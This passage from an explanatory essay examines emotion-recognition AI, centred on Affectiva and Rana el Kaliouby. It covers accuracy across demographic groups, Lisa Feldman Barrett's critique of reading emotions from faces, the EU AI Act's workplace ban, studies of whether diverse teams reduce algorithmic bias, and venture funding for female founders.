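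On 31,002 real photographs, their model was right 75.7% of the time, ranging from 99% for happiness to 29% for contempt. The team's main results don't include accuracy by ethnicity, age or gender, so readers can't tell from the paper whether balancing the faces made the model fairer. Synthetic faces may also carry stereotypes. If most of the older women in an image generator's training data are smiling gently, it may draw triumph in a 70-year-old woman as a gentle smile, and a classifier trained on those synthetic faces would learn the stereotype.

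### Whether the face shows the feeling

All of this assumes that a person's emotions can be read from their face. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of more than 1,000 papers. They concluded that the evidence doesn't support the common view that we can readily infer a person's emotional state from facial movements. They argued that people don't reliably scowl when they are angry, that people also scowl when they concentrate or are confused, and that findings from one culture or situation often fail to generalise to others. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* gives the example of somebody who looks furious but is only trying to read a menu without their reading glasses.

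If this is right, software that detects a lowered brow equally well in everyone could still misjudge anger more often in some cultures than in others. Subgroup tests would miss this if human coders supplied the labels. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* uses Affectiva's disgust classifier to make the point. Trained coders labeled the images, so the classifier learned to recognize when coders see disgust, which may not be when people feel it.

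El Kaliouby accepts much of this. In 2020 she told Science Focus, in *Rana el Kaliouby on teaching computers to read our emotions*, that there was little controversy about coding movements, but that inferring the emotion was "really complex" and she wouldn't say anybody had "cracked it yet". According to Affectiva, she also interviewed Barrett on the company's podcast. When Desmond asked about the criticism in *Empathic AI Making Headway; Skeptics Abound*, she called some of it accurate but simplistic, because it was aimed at companies that equate a smile with happiness. She argued that context can settle the meaning. For example, closed eyes at the wheel safely suggest that the driver is falling asleep. The example is good but easy, because sleepiness is a physical state with an obvious effect on the eyes. It doesn't show that a camera can tell an angry driver from one squinting into the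 sun.

Affectiva was less conciliatory and called the criticisms "not relevant" to its technology. Smart Eye's *The Validity of Facial Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2023) discusses the dispute in a podcast with Graham Page, the head of its advertising research business. Affectiva's *Face Value* argues that most of the company's work concerns individual facial movements rather than the emotions Barrett disputes, that its analysts know what the viewers were watching, and that the measured reactions are related to sales and to how widely people share an ad.

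This is a fairly strong reply for advertising. An analyst who averages the reactions of hundreds of viewers can learn that a joke works even if some of the smiles were polite, and can check the result against sales. But the criticism is still relevant, because *AFFDEX 2.0* still calculates anger as a weighted sum of a lowered brow, downturned mouth and pressed lips, and subtracts points for raised brows or a smile. Barrett and her colleagues reject this kind of inference. Software that judges a single driver or job applicant also can't reduce its errors by averaging across many people.

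### The European ban at work and in schools

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of software that infers emotions, the same three that Barrett and her colleagues had identified. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Schuhmann and colleagues warn users of their dataset about the ban. The law does not exempt software that is equally accurate for every group, partly because lawmakers were also worried about the power that employers and schools have over people.

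The Act separates movement from emotion much as el Kaliouby does. Detecting a smile or a frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, and fatigue counts as a physical state, so a drowsiness alarm for lorry drivers falls outside the ban. The ban does cover emotion recognition in video job interviews, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. In 2020 el Kaliouby defended such interviews on The Brainfluence Podcast as a way to reduce human bias, saying that the algorithm is "gender blind", "ethnically blind" and "age blind". This is hard to reconcile with her own argument about subgroups, because an algorithm that is never told an applicant's age can still misread a 66-year-old's face more often than a 20-year-old's.

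### Accurate systems can also do harm

Better accuracy does not answer Buolamwini's objection that "accurate systems can be abused." Software that recognises darker-skinned people more reliably is also better at tracking them. After *Gender Shades*, IBM quickly invited her to its headquarters and produced an improved model. She told Masters of Scale that shortly afterwards she saw a report that IBM had worked with the New York police on tools for searching surveillance video by features such as hair colour and facial hair.

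El Kaliouby told Kirkland that Affectiva refuses business involving surveillance, lie detection or people who have not consented, and Affectiva has since repeated that it doesn't license its technology for surveillance or security. She has given different reasons for this policy, and only the argument from consent meets Buolamwini's objection. She told Heuer that people in such settings have no opportunity to opt in, and that there is potential for bias and harm. She told Desmond that "the technology is not there yet to make sure you do it right", which is a much weaker commitment because it would lapse once the software was good enough.

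Consent is also harder to guarantee in the car industry, which became Affectiva's main target. El Kaliouby told Heuer that people in cars must know about the cameras and explicitly opt in. Six months later, MarketBeat asked her about people who don't want to be watched. She said she could imagine drivers switching the sensor off in some situations, but where safety was at stake, "you may not be allowed to turn it off".

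## 2018 to 2026: from diverse data to diverse teams and founders

El Kaliouby's main example of why it matters who builds the software is Affectiva's labelling team in Cairo, many of whom wore hijabs. In her 2021 interview with Kirkland, she said the labellers had pointed out that the training data did not reflect people who looked like them, or other minorities, and that Affectiva then added new data to train its models better. She credited "the diversity of our team". The Cairo Review's earlier profile, *The AI Guru*, quotes the reasoning behind this: "humans tend to solve problems that we know".

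Varied staff can reduce bias in this way only if an employee notices the gap and tells someone, someone with authority over the data acts, and the new data makes the software more accurate for the people it had been missing. The Cairo story includes every step except the last. El Kaliouby doesn't say how many videos Affectiva added, or how often the software misread women in hijabs before and after. An improvement is plausible, since adding people to the training set raised average accuracy in Affectiva's experiments, but she gives no evidence of one.

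It is also unclear how much the labellers' background mattered, because they had the further advantage of looking at the faces all day. El Kaliouby had herself been "the rare female programmer wearing a hijab", in Heuer's words, yet in her account it was the labellers who raised the problem. So having someone with the relevant experience in the company, even at the top, may not help much if that person rarely looks at the data.

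### Bonuses and an online course

By late 2020 Affectiva, then 100 people, had tied bonuses to what el Kaliouby called "implementing sustainable programs in our products to mitigate bias", according to Hendrick. This gives existing staff of any background a reason to care about bias. But as she describes it, staff earn the bonus for setting up a programme, which is easier than closing a gap in accuracy. Hendrick reports no amounts, criteria or results.

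Affectiva also tried to widen its pool of recruits. It normally took a few summer interns at its Boston headquarters, but in 2020 the programme was about to be cancelled because of the pandemic. Ronit Avni, whose company Localized connects students with employers and professional mentors, suggested moving it online. The result was EMPath, a five-week course for 53 students, which Avni and El Kaliouby describe in *Here's why AI needs a more diverse workforce* (2020). They wanted a mix of genders, ethnicities, cultures and cognitive styles so that the students would be more productive and creative together. Some students knew no computer science, while others attended MIT.

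After a couple of weeks of self-paced study, the students competed to design an application of emotion AI. The winning team proposed an affordable interactive mirror for older people and others who are isolated. The runners-up used emotion AI to tell online speakers how engaged their audience was.

As evidence of success, the article cites praise from a competition judge and one student. The founders wrote it that September, too early to know whether the students would find work in AI. They had mixed the students to get better projects, and could have checked whether the more mixed teams produced them, but they report no such comparison. They also don't report any effect on bias in Affectiva's software, which a short course for students was unlikely to have.

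### Buolamwini's mirror

In the Masters of Scale podcast episode released on 18 September 2024, el Kaliouby said that AI needed a wider range of people building it. Buolamwini agreed, but added that she was "the black computer scientist who built the Aspire Mirror", which had failed to detect her face.

The Aspire Mirror, a student project at MIT, used half-silvered glass to lay a digital image, such as a lion or Serena Williams, over the viewer's reflection. Buolamwini added a webcam and face-tracking code she found online to make the image follow her head. The code detected a crude face she had drawn on her palm, and a white plastic mask before she had it halfway on, but did not consistently detect her. She told Masters of Scale that reusing code is like buying ready-made parts for a garden fence, and that changing the people without changing such processes could still "perpetuate that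 kind of discrimination".

Buolamwini's story supports part of el Kaliouby's claim, because a light-skinned student could have finished the mirror without discovering the fault. But she discovered it only after she had built it into the mirror, and people don't always act on the problems they notice. As an undergraduate, she had programmed a robot to play peekaboo, and it detected her fair-skinned roommate but had trouble detecting her. According to el Kaliouby's narration, she didn't pursue that problem. The second failure, with the mirror, led to the research that became *Gender Shades*.

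That research also showed her how a skewed process can sustain itself. A leading benchmark for face software was over 70% male and 80% lighter-skinned, partly because researchers had used photographs of public figures. Researchers also collected pictures with automatic face detectors, which failed more often on darker faces. Anyone who collects photographs this way, whatever their background, will get too few dark-skinned faces unless they check the pictures the detector rejected. El Kaliouby's remedies, testing by group and monitoring after release, are also processes that even a team of very similar people could follow.

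### An experiment with 400 programmers

Stories like these can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the data. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tried to do so in *Biased Programmers?*, using an experiment on about 400 machine learning engineers. Each engineer had to write an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total.

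The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group received training data with a realistic skew in who was included.
- One received representative data.
- One received the skewed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- One received the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the skew.

The test also included pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, so any difference between the two predictions had to come from gender.

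Skewed data caused most of the bias. Representative data reduced it, and a third of that benefit came from engineers working longer when they had better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given the paper didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

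Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers, or engineers who showed less implicit gender bias on a psychological test, wrote less biased code. But they found that engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. VentureBeat corrected its headline and article after misinterpreting these findings.

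Averaging two engineers' predictions helps more when their errors are less correlated. If each engineer's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r* with the other's, the errors of the average have a variance of (1 + *r*)/2. With invented correlations of 0.8 for two men and 0.4 for a man and a woman, the variance would fall to 0.9 for the two men and 0.7 for the mixed pair. Averaging can't remove an error that both engineers share. If skewed data leads both to underrate women by five points, their average will do the same.

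This is evidence against the idea that a more varied set of programmers will each write fairer code. It doesn't refute the Cairo story, because the labellers in Cairo got the company to change its data, whereas the engineers in the experiment had to use the data they were given. The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so nobody had a colleague who might have asked why some people were missing from the data.

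Only about 5% of the engineers, some 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to say much about them. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the experiment in advance, they planned to include 200 professional developers, but the team recruited 60 freelancers. The other engineers came from a university bootcamp and had little work experience on average.

### What teams and labellers notice

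Interviews with working teams fit the Cairo story better. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal about how diversity had affected their work. One said their team had revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions, which standard models had failed to represent. Others said a deaf colleague had changed how they designed their product.

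These accounts make it more believable that varied teams notice gaps, but the researchers didn't measure whether the software made fewer errors. They acknowledge that they knew who the participants were, and that participants may have said what sounded good. Nobody mentioned conflict or slower decisions, both of which earlier studies of diverse teams had found. The group also had little ethnic diversity, with 20 white participants and one Black participant.

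*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), another study of practitioners, lists a team of similar people and a failure to consider the variety of users as separate warning signs of possible bias. The distinction is useful because a team of similar people can still learn about other users by asking them, and even a varied team can forget some.

Labellers matter in a different way, because their judgements become the correct answers that a classifier learns from. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses 1,001 descriptions of events that had made their writers feel a particular emotion. Labellers read each description without the word for the emotion and tried to pick it from a list of seven. With five labellers per description, 27.8% of the labels for men's texts were wrong, compared with 23.6% for women's. A classifier trained on such labels would learn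 to misread men more often, even if men had written half the texts. The figures compare texts by the writer's gender, not the labeller's, so they don't show that a more mixed group of labellers would do better.

For faces, there is some reason to think it might. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged expressions more negatively when they saw the other person as a racial outsider. This finding counts both for and against Affectiva, because its Cairo team made an American company more diverse but mostly labelled faces from other countries.

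### From teams to founders

In 2021 el Kaliouby was fairly optimistic about funding. She told Kirkland that representation at venture capital firms was improving, and that as a founder she had preferred investors with diverse partners because they tended to understand Affectiva's problems better. By 2026 she was an investor herself and was more worried. At South by Southwest in Austin on 15 March (the date is from AI Directory's *Rana el Kaliouby warns AI may widen the wealth gap for women*), her interviewer showed headlines about new AI start-ups, all with male founders. According to Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*, she said that AI was indeed "a boys club" and that the economic gap would widen "like crazy" if women didn't get funding.

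That spring she made a related argument about products at an MIT conference, in Masters of Scale's *ChatGPT doesn’t want you to email your ex*. She said one leading humanoid robot could fold laundry and tidy a living room but looked so frightening that she wouldn't want it in her house. She thought its makers were obsessed with what it could do and had neglected how it would live with people. She contrasted it with a warmer, more sociable robot from a company run by a young woman, Grace Brown.

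Her argument now covers errors, products and money, and evidence about one doesn't settle the others. Showing that mixed teams make fewer errors requires error rates, while showing that they make different products requires comparing what different teams make. Whether women get a fair share of the gains depends on who owns the companies, and would matter even if all-male teams built excellent robots.

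The robots are weak evidence about products, because el Kaliouby didn't say who was on the teams and only wondered aloud whether they were diverse. A robot might also look forbidding because its makers designed it for factories, or because a friendly face costs money. Her interviewer, Sinan Aral, said warmth had been one of the best predictors of success in a negotiation contest between AI agents, because warm agents reached more deals. That supports her view that social skills are useful in AI, but it isn't evidence that men neglect them.

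Much better evidence comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used text analysis to study US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 (more than 430,000, according to IESE Insight). Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents by all-male teams. That difference is relative, so if 10% of the men's patents had that focus, 13.5% of the women's would. The pattern held across decades and research areas, which makes it harder to attribute to women working in different fields. But women were only 12.8% of US inventors receiving patents in 2020, Koning wrote in The Conversation.

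The study can't prove that being a woman caused an inventor to choose a topic, and it isn't about AI. But it fits el Kaliouby's remark that people solve the problems they know, and it supports her case for diverse founders better than her comments about robots do.

### Who gets the money

The funding figures support her "boys club" remark on some measures but not others. Fortune (2026) reported PitchBook data showing that US start-ups with at least one female founder raised a record $73.6 billion in 2025, up from $44.7 billion in 2023, and for the first time received over a quarter of all US venture money. But Anthropic and Scale AI accounted for more than $30 billion of the 2025 total. The number of deals fell for the fourth year in a row, with the steepest declines among all-female teams. In 2022, all-female teams had received 2% of the money, while companies with founders of both sexes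 received about 18%.

So two companies took about two-fifths of the record total, and the falling number of deals supports el Kaliouby's concern. These figures don't measure the wealth gap, because they count a company in full even if only one of its several founders is a woman and she owns few shares. Investors also share in the gains, and men make up 82% of the decision-makers at US venture firms managing at least $50 million. El Kaliouby said at MIT that this is why she wants more women among the investors in her own fund.

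Later reports from 2026 are mixed. In *Can AI help female founders?*, Hinchliffe (2026) reported that female founders were as optimistic about fundraising as men for the first time, according to the investment firm January Ventures, though this does not show that they raised more money. In October, Hinchliffe (2026) wrote in *Female Founders Fund is changing its strategy to get a bigger stake* that a fund for women's start-ups was relaxing its ownership targets so that it could invest in AI companies at all. Smaller stakes would give the fund a smaller share of the gains from each success.

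El Kaliouby has a financial interest in this argument. She said in Austin that women ran three of the four companies her fund, Blue Tulip Ventures, had invested in. If her talks persuade other investors to back women, those companies may find it easier to raise money, and her fund's shares in them may rise in value. Her criticism of cold, functional robots also matches the fund's strategy of favouring what she calls human-centric AI. None of this makes her wrong. She was also open about wanting returns, telling the MIT audience that she has "to invest in the winning companies" and does not invest only in women.

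El Kaliouby can use her fund to influence how technology is built as well as who builds it. She said in Austin that Blue Tulip asks founders about the ethics of their technology, and doesn't invest if they haven't thought about this and aren't open to doing so. An investor could also make testing by group a condition of funding for every founder. El Kaliouby didn't say whether Blue Tulip does this, or how many founders it has turned down.
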